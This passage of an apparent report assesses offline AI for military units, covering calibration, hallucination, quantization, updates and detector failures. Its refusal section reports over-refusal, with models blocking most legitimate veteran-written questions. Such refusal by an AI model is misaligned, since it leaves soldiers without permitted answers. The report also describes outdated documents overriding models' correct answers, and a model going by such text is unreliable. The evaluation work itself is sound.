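| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

On math, the small model was almost as well calibrated as GPT-5 and much better at ranking its answers by confidence. On factual questions, which are closer to what soldiers look up, its calibration was only as good as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was poor. The small model answered 5.8% of these questions correctly, so its calibration error of 0.459 means it was badly overconfident. Newer frontier models have since replaced both large models in the table.

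The result shows that a developer can improve a small model's calibration without enlarging it, and that some of the improvement carries over to a subject the model never trained on. But another version, which took its confidence from a separate part of the training system, had the lowest calibration error on math (0.061) and one of the highest on facts (0.665). Good calibration in one subject is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in another.

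### Questions about things that don't exist

A soldier who mishears a radio call may ask a model about a missile or a drug that doesn't exist, and the model should say that it doesn't recognize the name. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models do this, using more than 60,000 invented names such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They built the names from parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They counted a reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

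The wording of the question made a large difference. These are the hallucination rates for invented medical, scientific and legal terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
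| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |

A question about what something means presumes that it exists, and many models answer as if it does. Software could first prompt the model with a question about whether it exists, and warn the soldier if the answer is no. This check would be especially useful for gpt-oss-20b, which several military products rely on.

More parameters helped only up to a point. Within the Qwen3 family, rates generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama usually did worse than the 8-billion one.

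Training on a specialist field had mixed effects too. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. But BioMistral hallucinated more often than its base model (76% against 67%), as did the legal model SaulLM (90% against 64%). Learning more of a field's vocabulary may make an invented term look more plausible, so military fine-tuning may not make a model more careful about military terms.

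A low hallucination rate has drawbacks. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones. In a sample of 64 abstentions, 17% still contained a false claim about something related. Jung and Gonen also found that models treat rare real concepts much like invented ones, so a model that makes up a meaning for a fictional disease is a poor source on obscure real diseases.

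Web search often helps commercial assistants abstain, because a search for an invented name finds nothing. Jung and Gonen point out that national security users often can't search the web. Searching the unit's own library could partly replace web search if the library covers the subject well enough that finding nothing is evidence that the name is invented.

### Refusing is a different behavior

A refusal can look like an abstention because the soldier gets no answer either way, but a model refuses because of a rule, whether or not it has the answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) counts three kinds of reply separately: refusals on grounds of safety or policy, deflections that give a generic answer or change the subject, and "lacks info" replies, in which the model declines because it lacks the knowledge. US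 Army veterans wrote the 221 questions and chose ones that a model might treat as unsafe.

| Model | Refuses | Deflects | Lacks information |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.6% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 55.1% | 9.2% | 0.5% |

No model in the study gave "lacks info" replies to more than 0.8% of these questions. The contrast is clearest for gpt-oss-20b, which refused nearly all of them but tried to answer nearly every question in SimpleQA, usually wrongly. A tester who counted refusals as abstentions would conclude that this model is extremely cautious, even though it almost never declines for lack of knowledge.

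Abstentions and refusals also call for different responses. An abstention gives the soldier reason to distrust any answer the model gives on the subject, while a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. After a refusal, opening the manual may be quickest. An interface that labels the two differently would save some time.

### How quantization changes confidence

A compressed variant can give the same answer as its parent with very different confidence. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-option question. The parent gives the options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the variant gives them 0.95 and 0.05. An accuracy test would find no change, but at a confidence threshold of 0.9 the parent abstains and the variant answers.

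In tests of eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, 4-bit storage increased expected calibration error (ECE) in 58 to 67% of the combinations of model and question set, depending on the conversion method. Confidence can shift in either direction. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident than the original models, with drops of 10 to 13% for some pairs of model and task. A developer therefore can't correct every variant by the same amount.

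The choice of sample used for quantization gives some control over which of the parent model's decisions are preserved. Yang and colleagues filled part of the sample with questions on which the parent model had low confidence. Making these three quarters of the sample best preserved the parent's decisions about whether a passage answers a question, while smaller shares worked better for ordinary multiple-choice questions. An assistant that searches manuals depends more on judging whether a passage answers the question.

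Ranking seems to survive quantization better than calibration does. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 across four subjects, which ranked in the same order at both precisions, with arts first, then history, geography and science.

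Another measure, the M-ratio, gave very different results. It compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it should, given the model's ability in the subject. On this measure, arts went from worst at 5 bits (0.61) to best at 16 bits (1.54). Cacioli had used the M-ratio at 5 bits to choose a subject for extra training, but the trained model showed no significant improvement when tested at 16 bits. The study covers only one model, and the M-ratio is unstable when the underlying ability score is low, as it was here. Even so, the result is a good reason to diagnose a model in the same format that soldiers will use.

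Setting the abstention threshold on the compressed variant avoids much of the problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used questions with known answers to set thresholds that would keep the risk of error below 10%. Three models stayed under that limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of questions they answered varied more with precision, so a 4-bit variant that stays under the limit may abstain more often than its parent.

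### Checks a unit can run locally

A confidence figure says how likely an answer is to be wrong, but a check can sometimes show that it is wrong. Units have several kinds available:

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Guesses that change from one try to the next | Errors that the model repeats | Often 5 to 10 times the computing |
| Second model | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models learned | Memory for both, or time to swap them |
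| Internal activations | Answers that the model processes like known falsehoods | Probably, false facts it learned as true | Labeled examples for every variant |
| Stored document | Invented or misremembered facts | Errors in the document, or the wrong page | A prepared library and reading time |
| Rules | Impossible values | Plausible wrong values | Almost nothing to run, but experts must write them |
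| Operator's knowledge | Advice that doesn't fit the situation | Errors in subjects the operator doesn't know | Time and attention |

### Asking the same model again

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and comparing the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to name an oil producer that is a close ally of the United States. In ten tries, it answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each.

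Software can turn this into a number by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −sum over groups of share × ln(share)

Here that is 0.35 for Saudi Arabia and 0.23 for each of the other answers, for a total of about 1.50. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. A high value usually suggests that the model is guessing, but part of the spread here comes from a vague question, since Kuwait is also an American ally.

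Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question catches arbitrary inventions, which tend to change from one try to the next. It can't catch a false claim that the model learned in training, because every sample comes from the same parameters and is likely to repeat it. Vipulanandan and colleagues found that quantization slightly weakened such methods, but the methods still worked at 4 bits.

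The check uses a lot of time and power. On a MacBook Air, gpt-oss-20b generates 23 tokens per second, so ten 100-token answers produced one after another take about 43 seconds. If the model reasons at length before each answer, the check can take many minutes.

For multiple-choice questions, software can change the order of the options instead. Small models often favor options in a particular position. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model which items would be most useful at home in a power failure. The 16-bit version chose the right answer, flashlights and batteries, in all eight orders they tried. The 4-bit version chose whichever option came first in the four orders that kept the original sequence but started at a different option each time. Averaging its probabilities over those four orders cancelled this preference and gave the right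 answer.

Across 1,200 questions, averaging raised that 4-bit model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and lowered its ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. But a 6-bit variant scored 51.2% in a single pass, reading less than half as much data from memory as the 4-bit variant did in four. If the larger file fits, the extra bits are a better use of battery power than the extra passes. Khan and colleagues used the simplest kind of rounding, so better conversion methods would probably narrow the gap between the two variants.

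### Asking a second model

When two models disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and the operator knows to look further. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. They would both be wrong on 4% of questions if their errors were independent, but on about 7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.21. Two copies of the same model, run without randomness, are both wrong on the same 20%, so the second copy adds no information.

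The figure of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured the average correlation between the errors of ten models that judged other models' answers. A standard formula converts a correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges this gives 10 ÷ 2.89 = 3.5, which matches their estimate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and the best single judge beat the panel.

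Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

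Choosing an unrelated second model helps to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. Pairing EdgeRunner 20B with its parent, gpt-oss-20b, would therefore be a poor choice, and a model from another family would be better. Changing the type of model may not be enough, however, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for grading made correlated errors.

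A second model also takes up memory that one better model could use. On a 16 GB laptop, two 7-billion-parameter models at 4 bits take up about as much memory as one 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. If the larger model is clearly more accurate, it may prevent more errors than the pair would catch.

The same formula applies to a drone's camera. Ten frames from half a second of video usually show the same side of a vehicle in the same light. If errors in those frames have a correlation of 0.9, the ten frames provide only as much information as 1.1 independent frames. A view from another angle or from a different sensor, such as a thermal camera, should add more information than further frames, because whatever caused an error in the first view is less likely to affect the second.

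### Reading internal activations

A developer can train a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether an answer is true. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, on a graphics processor with 8 GB of memory. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 using the activations of a single layer. They require only one pass through the model, so they use far less power than repeated sampling.

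Those figures probably overstate how well a probe would work in the field. The benchmarks supplied the true and false answers, so the probes never classified text that the models had written. Aiersilan also trained and tested each probe on the same set of questions. On questions about common misconceptions, the simplest probes still misclassified nearly one answer in five. Repeated sampling scored close to chance in the same study, but the comparison was unfair because sampling measures a model's uncertainty about a question, not the truth of a supplied answer.

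If a model learned a false range for a missile in training, a probe may not catch the error, because the model's activations may look the same as they would for a true range. The developer needs to retrain or at least retest the probe for each compressed variant, since quantization changes activations.

### Documents, rules and the operator

Stored documents, such as official manuals, are usually the best check on a fact because people wrote them without the model's help, so the model's errors don't carry over into them. The software can show the passage beside the answer, or treat an empty search result as a reason to abstain.

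Some of that independence disappears if the same model is used to check whether the passage supports the answer. Quantization shifted this kind of decision in Yang and colleagues' tests. The model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input, may help with this check. Aiersilan found that when the benchmark supplied a relevant passage, attention was more scattered for false answers than for true ones, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94. The signal was much weaker without a passage.

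Rules are checks in ordinary software. A program can reject a grid reference outside the area of operations, recalculate a fuel total, compare a part number with the catalog, or block a drug dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. These checks run almost instantly and don't depend on what the model learned. On a drone, a rule might reject a detected "tank" that appears to be two meters long or to move at 300 km/h.

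A rule catches only the errors its writer anticipated. If a generator's tank holds 57 liters and the model outputs 45, a check that the value lies between 10 and 200 liters will pass it. A table of each generator's tank capacity would catch the error, but then the software might as well take the figure from the table instead of from the model.

The operator may know things that aren't in any model or document on the device, such as that a bridge on the proposed route collapsed yesterday. An experienced mechanic will notice a torque setting that is ten times too high. But people often ask a model because they don't know the answer. A medic can judge advice about a tourniquet better than a translation from Korean. Jung and Gonen warn that users tend to rely on models blindly in the fields where they lack expertise.

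Writing down a rough estimate before seeing the model's answer may help operators, since a fluent answer can easily change what they think they knew. This takes a few seconds and makes a large discrepancy obvious. When nobody present can make an estimate, the unit needs a document or a rule, or a much higher threshold for letting the model answer.

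## Old knowledge and updates over slow links

Stored manuals are a good check on a model only while they are current. On a cut-off device, the model, the documents and the live data were last updated at different times, and users usually can't tell which one an answer came from. Newer files would help, but sending a whole language model over a tactical radio link can take days or weeks. Cut-off units therefore depend mostly on small updates, which can leave devices with different versions.

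### Three dates on one device

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. A document's date is the day someone last revised it, even if the unit copied it onto the laptop more recently. The synchronization time is when the device last received live data. A soldier who sees the map refresh may assume everything on the laptop is equally current, although the model's training data may have ended two years ago.

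Which date matters depends on the question. The lifetimes below are rough estimates.

| Information | Goes out of date within | Date to check |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Years | Document |
| Equipment data | Months or years | Document |
| Enemy tactics | Days to months | Document or latest intelligence report |
| Radio frequencies and call signs | Often a day | Document |
| Unit positions | Minutes | Last synchronization |

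If a vehicle is moving at 30 km/h and its last position report is 40 minutes old, it may be 20 km from its symbol on the map. The knowledge cutoff matters whenever the model answers from memory, which it should never do for frequencies or positions.

### How old a model is on arrival

OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the model was 13 months out of date at release. By December 2026 it was almost two and a half years out of date. Fine-tuning it on newer documents updates its knowledge only of the subjects those documents cover.

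Newer models have a similar lag. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and an estimated cutoff of December 2024 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, both released in 2026.

A model's knowledge often declines well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates when scores dropped. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

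| Model | Developer's cutoff | Measured drop | Cutoff the model gives | Later questions it declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | July 2023 | September 2021 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | November 2023 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | November 2023 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | December 2023 | 81% |
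| Ministral 8B | Not stated | January 2023 | October 2023 | 92% |

One likely reason for the early drops is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a model trained soon afterward had few descriptions of it in its training data. Some models have two drops, perhaps because their developers added a smaller amount of newer text late in training.

Even on events before July 2023, gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.34 out of 2. At least on news, gaps in its knowledge of earlier events lower its score more than outdated training data does.

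The measured date also depends on the kind of fact. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, Pęzik and colleagues found the last drop in September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to chance on data from after mid-2021. A developer who wants to know how current a model is on enemy missiles would have to test it on dated questions about missiles.

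### Asking the model

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. The date gpt-oss-20b gave, September 2021, was almost three years too early. That was the cutoff of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, so the model may have picked up the date from text about GPT-3.5. The device should display a cutoff date supplied by the developer.

Small models are also poor at indicating which dated facts they can recall correctly. Qian and colleagues let models choose between "I know this value" and a best guess. Two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters chose "I know this value" for about 70% of the facts. On the questions that could not be answered by repeating last month's figure, they were right only 36 to 37% of the time, while guessing would score about 27%. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 38% of the facts it marked as known and 31% of the others, so its choices were almost no help in telling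 which answers were correct. GPT-5 was underconfident, marking 38% of the facts as known but answering 76% correctly.

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less likely to decline questions about events after their training cutoff. The two Gemma models fit that pattern, but Ministral 8B declined nearly all such questions, so training seems to matter at least as much as size. gpt-oss-20b tried to answer 72% of these questions, despite instructions to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

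Software can put today's date in a model's instructions, but the model can state that date correctly and still choose verbs as if it were another year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models continued openings such as "In 2023 there" with a past verb or a present or future one. The year at which the choice switches is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. When the instructions named a different year, the models stated that year in 94.6% of cases, but their verb choices matched it in only 1.7%.

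Including a date in the question can still help when the model has learned both an old fact and its replacement. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on who held posts such as head of state or chief executive. When asked without a date, the models gave the older answer for 4 to 10% of the newer facts they could produce when given one. Starting the question with "As of" and a date on which the newer fact was true recovered the newer answer in 61 to 81% of those cases. A soldier would use today's date, which may be years past the training cutoff, so the gain could be smaller. Adding a date cannot help with changes that happened after training ended.

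### When a document contradicts the model

If the software retrieves a newer document, the model usually follows it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, then asked them about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models saw the sentence only after answering, the figures fell to 85% and 84%. These are data-center models, so small ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason to retrieve the document before the model first answers. A soldier who wants to correct an answer may do better to start a new conversation.

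How a document is written also affects whether a model accepts an update. An older experiment, which Jeripity Venkata discusses, replaced a name in a passage but left the surrounding details unchanged, and models ignored the change about 47% of the time. Another experiment used fluent passages written around the new claim, and models followed about 96% of them. Armies often amend a manual by changing one line, and a model may be less likely to accept the new figure if the text around it still describes the old part.

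The models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed false sentences, so an outdated manual can do harm even when the model has learned the current answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. In one of their experiments, a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document, as many developers do to reduce hallucination, raised those shares to 66% and 75%. The models followed current documents in 97 to 100% of trials.

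Putting a publication date on the document barely helped. Stating when its advice stopped applying worked much better, at least for large models. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 test cases. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters improved less, so keeping expired documents out of their search results is safer.

Ordinary retrieval searches by meaning, so if a rule changes from 30 days to 60, it scores both versions almost equally, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The paper cites a system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes another study in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the search also found the current ones.

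Retrieving more text does not reliably help. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a net loss of 10 correct answers on 74 questions with conflicting versions when the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens. It also reports a net loss of three on 26 questions without a conflict, nearly the same proportion, so the extra text seems to have hurt in general.

A unit with an older vehicle still needs the older instructions, so not every old manual should be deleted. Each document should list its expiry date, if it has one, and the equipment versions it covers, so that the software can filter on both before it searches.

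### How long a transfer takes

The minimum transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The gpt-oss-20b file is 12.8 GiB, or about 110 billion bits, so sending it at 1 Mbit/s takes at least 110,000 seconds.

| File | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 64 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manual page of plain text | 3 KB | 0.02 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Add-on for a language model | 50 MB | under 7 minutes | 1.7 hours |
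| Library of 100,000 pages | 300 MB | 40 minutes | 10.4 hours |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8 GiB | 30.5 hours | 19.9 days |

An image detector with 50 million parameters stored at 8 bits each also takes up 50 MB, so a unit can replace a drone's entire detector in the time it takes to send an add-on for a language model.

These times hold only if the link never fails and carries nothing else. If a unit can use it for only two hours a day, sending the language model takes over two weeks at 1 Mbit/s and about eight months at 64 kbit/s. If the link failed about once an hour and the software restarted the download each time, the file would almost never finish. Cutting the file into 1 MB pieces solves this, because an interruption then loses at most 8 seconds of transfer at 1 Mbit/s. A company with 50 laptops should also download the file once and copy it locally, rather than send it 50 times over the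 same radio.

### What to send

Of these updates, only replacing the whole model can improve everything at once, including general knowledge and reasoning. It also takes the longest to send, and it needs the most retesting because it changes the most behavior.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that modifies a model without replacing it. In the common low-rank type, the software leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. At 16 bits per weight, adapters for 190 such matrices are about 50 MB.

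Adapters suit changes in behavior, such as a new report format, better than changes in fact. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites studies in which models often failed to apply facts edited directly into their weights when answering questions that depended on those facts. If an adapter teaches a model that a supply depot has moved, the model might give the new location but still plan a route to the old one. The studies tested other ways of editing weights, so adapters may do better or worse, but it makes sense to test them with the same kind of follow-up question.

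When a fact changes, adding a new document is usually the better choice. The document is small, a person can read it before loading it, and removing it undoes the change.

Live data needs small updates sent often. Software such as Ditto's lets nearby devices exchange these without a server. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that Ditto and two other companies had met the goals of Project COD, a US effort to build a shared database for unmanned systems with poor links. When two devices have been out of contact, they may hold different positions for the same vehicle. If the software keeps the entry with the later timestamp, a device whose clock runs fast can replace a newer report with an older one.

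A physical drive is often the fastest way to deliver a whole model. A courier who delivers the 12.8 GiB file in four hours matches a steady link of 7.6 Mbit/s, and the delivery requires no radio transmission. But the courier may be in danger, and many military networks restrict removable drives because they can carry malware.

### Mixed versions, bad files and approval

If an update reaches only half a battalion's laptops, two companies can ask the same question and get different answers. Their headquarters may mistake this for a real disagreement about the situation. Every answer sent up the chain of command should therefore include the versions of the model and documents used to produce it.

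A single device can also end up with incompatible parts. An adapter works properly only with the parent model that developers trained it for. If an update replaces the retrieval software that converts text into numbers but keeps the old numbers for stored passages, searches may return unrelated pages. The safest method is to list every file in the update, check that all have arrived, and then switch to the new set in one step. Keeping the previous set lets the unit return to it if needed, but for gpt-oss-20b that takes another 12.8 GiB of storage.

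A damaged model file may still load and produce fluent text. Before installing an update, the device can compute the file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit does, and compare it with the expected hash. This doesn't prove where the file came from, since someone who replaces the file can replace the expected hash too. To prove its origin, the sender has to sign the update with a secret key, and the device must already have the matching public key when it loses contact.

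Security approval can take longer than the transfer. If a review takes four weeks, cutting the transfer from 30 hours to 7 minutes shortens the total wait by only about 4%. Approving the update process in advance, with fixed tests that every new file must pass, would save more time. Routine documents could go through a quicker check than a new model.

### The Navy's underwater drones

The US Navy's Project AMMO shows how much an organization can shorten this cycle. Its models help underwater drones tell explosives from harmless objects such as fish traps. The models need regular retraining because the seabed looks different from one sea to another and enemies change their tactics, according to a Navy official quoted by Latent AI, one of the project's contractors.

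According to *Arize Ai*, a product page from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, developers update a model by monitoring it in use, bringing data back from the drones, retraining the model, converting it for each type of chip, validating it and sending it out again. gCaptain reports that drones can now receive new models remotely when they surface, so sailors no longer have to take the drones out of the water.

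Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an update at a fall 2023 exercise took a few days instead of six months, a 97% reduction. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by Domino, another contractor, reports six days for deployment and another six for retraining, which used to take 12 months. Domino adds that the project met strict accreditation requirements, so security approval need not take months. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that the Navy turned to the company again in May 2026 for help against Iranian mines. The figures for update speed don't show how many more mines the updated models found.

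The retraining cycle also depends on devices sending data back. A thousand sonar images of 1 MB each take 2.2 hours to send at 1 Mbit/s, about 20 times as long as it takes to send a 50 MB detector. If a conflict cuts the link, as it could for the system planned at Special Operations Command Pacific, retraining stops when the enemy is most likely to change tactics.

A unit could retrain a detector itself. Latent AI claims that its tools let operators refine models in minutes with data gathered in the field. Two units that do this will soon have different models, and neither has an outside tester to confirm that retraining improved its model.

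Attack drones that fly only once, like many used in Ukraine, are easier to keep current because a workshop can install new software on the next batch before handing it out. Drones left over from earlier batches still have the old version. Unless the workshop labels them, a pilot may not know which version a drone has until it behaves unexpectedly in flight.

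## Battlefield conditions unlike the training data

An edge model with the latest update can still fail when the battlefield differs from its training data. In a 2026 test, camouflage alone cut one military vehicle detector's score by about a third. Users often get no warning of such failures, because the model's confidence scores can be just as high for images unlike any it trained on.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

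| What changes | Military example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| How things look | A detector trained on clear color photos receives smoke, snow or thermal images | It misses the vehicle or mislabels it |
| How common targets are | The test range had as many tanks as trucks, but a road has one tank per hundred vehicles | Most of its alarms are false |
| What a label means | The enemy captures friendly tanks and uses them | It gets the type right and the side wrong |
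| Which objects exist | A ground robot that nobody had built when training ended | It ignores the robot or picks another label from its list |

Each kind of mismatch between the training data and the battlefield needs its own remedy. Adding snowy photos to the training data helps a detector find tanks in snow, but it doesn't help the detector identify a captured tank, which looks the same before and after capture. Only outside information, such as a report from the unit that lost the tank, can correct its label as friendly or enemy.

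A change in a building's status can be deadly even when no image detector is involved. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and says former US military officials blamed outdated data supplied by people, not AI. An image detector would have correctly labeled the school a building both before and after the change.

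### When real targets become rare

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are real. It depends on how common the targets are:

precision = t × p ÷ (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of vehicles that are tanks, t is the share of tanks that the detector flags, and f is the share of other vehicles that it flags by mistake. Suppose t is 90% and f is 2%, and the detector examines 1,000 vehicles:

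| Tanks present | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 20 | 4% |

The detector works equally well in every row. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of tanks and trucks would correctly report 98% precision, but a unit using it to watch a civilian road would find that two in three alarms were false. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in June 2026 that Ukrainian drones were attacking Russian supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front, on roads that civilians also use.

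To reach 90% precision with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% and still find nine of the tanks. If a detection counted only when a second sensor with the same error rates also identified the vehicle as a tank, precision would rise to 95%, assuming the two sensors' errors were independent, but the pair would miss about two tanks in ten instead of one.

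Software can also correct the detector's confidence if the unit has a rough idea of how common tanks are. If the detector is well calibrated on a test with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a tank. On a road with one tank per 99 other vehicles, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the corrected confidence is about 8%. This works only if tanks and other vehicles still look as they did in the test.

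### Weather and viewing angle

In 2021, a U.S. Air Force general described an experimental program that had first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When officials then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

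Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and mapping system, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers, according to Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. The numbers come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Air Force Times gives no comparable score for people in bad weather, who presumably do worse too.

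Maven has changed a lot since then. The US agency that analyzes satellite imagery has introduced formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from its own part of Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation means that a model met the agency's criteria, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven an official long-term program. Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 numbers that month, though they are a poor guide to how well Maven works now.

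Newer tests show more clearly which conditions reduce accuracy. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered increasingly large parts of photos of 18 vehicle types with gray marks that either imitated rain or snow or formed solid bars. With about 80% of the image covered, a model with 320 million parameters lost 22 percentage points of accuracy under bars, which leave whole sections of a vehicle visible, and 60 under rain, which breaks up every edge.

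Smaller models suffered more. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over all levels of snow, from none to complete cover, and divided the result by its accuracy on clean images. Multiplying the two published figures gives the average accuracy in snow:

| Parameters | Accuracy on clean images | Share kept in snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 70.5% | 47.4% | 33% |
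| 320 million | 81.0% | 60.4% | 49% |
| 1.88 billion | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63% |

The larger models took in sharper images too, so size may not explain the whole difference. Design also matters. A transformer, the design behind most language models, and a convolutional network of similar size were equally accurate on clean images, but in snow the transformer kept 60% of its accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38%. Some Ukrainian drones use convolutional networks.

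Training only a model's last layer on military photos raised its accuracy on clean images from 55.6% to 88.0% but barely changed its accuracy in snow. The share of clean accuracy it kept in snow fell from 54% to 36%, which works out to an average accuracy in snow of 30% before fine-tuning and 32% after. The model appeared less robust only because its clean accuracy had risen so much. The danger is that soldiers who are used to 88% accuracy may keep trusting the model when it starts to snow.

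A classifier's performance can vary widely between real videos. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga et al., 2026) tested one classifier on images of vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It scored 81% on the first, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, depending on video quality. The unweighted average of 71% obscures the fact that the classifier was wrong more often than right on the second video.

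### Camouflage, decoys and wrecks

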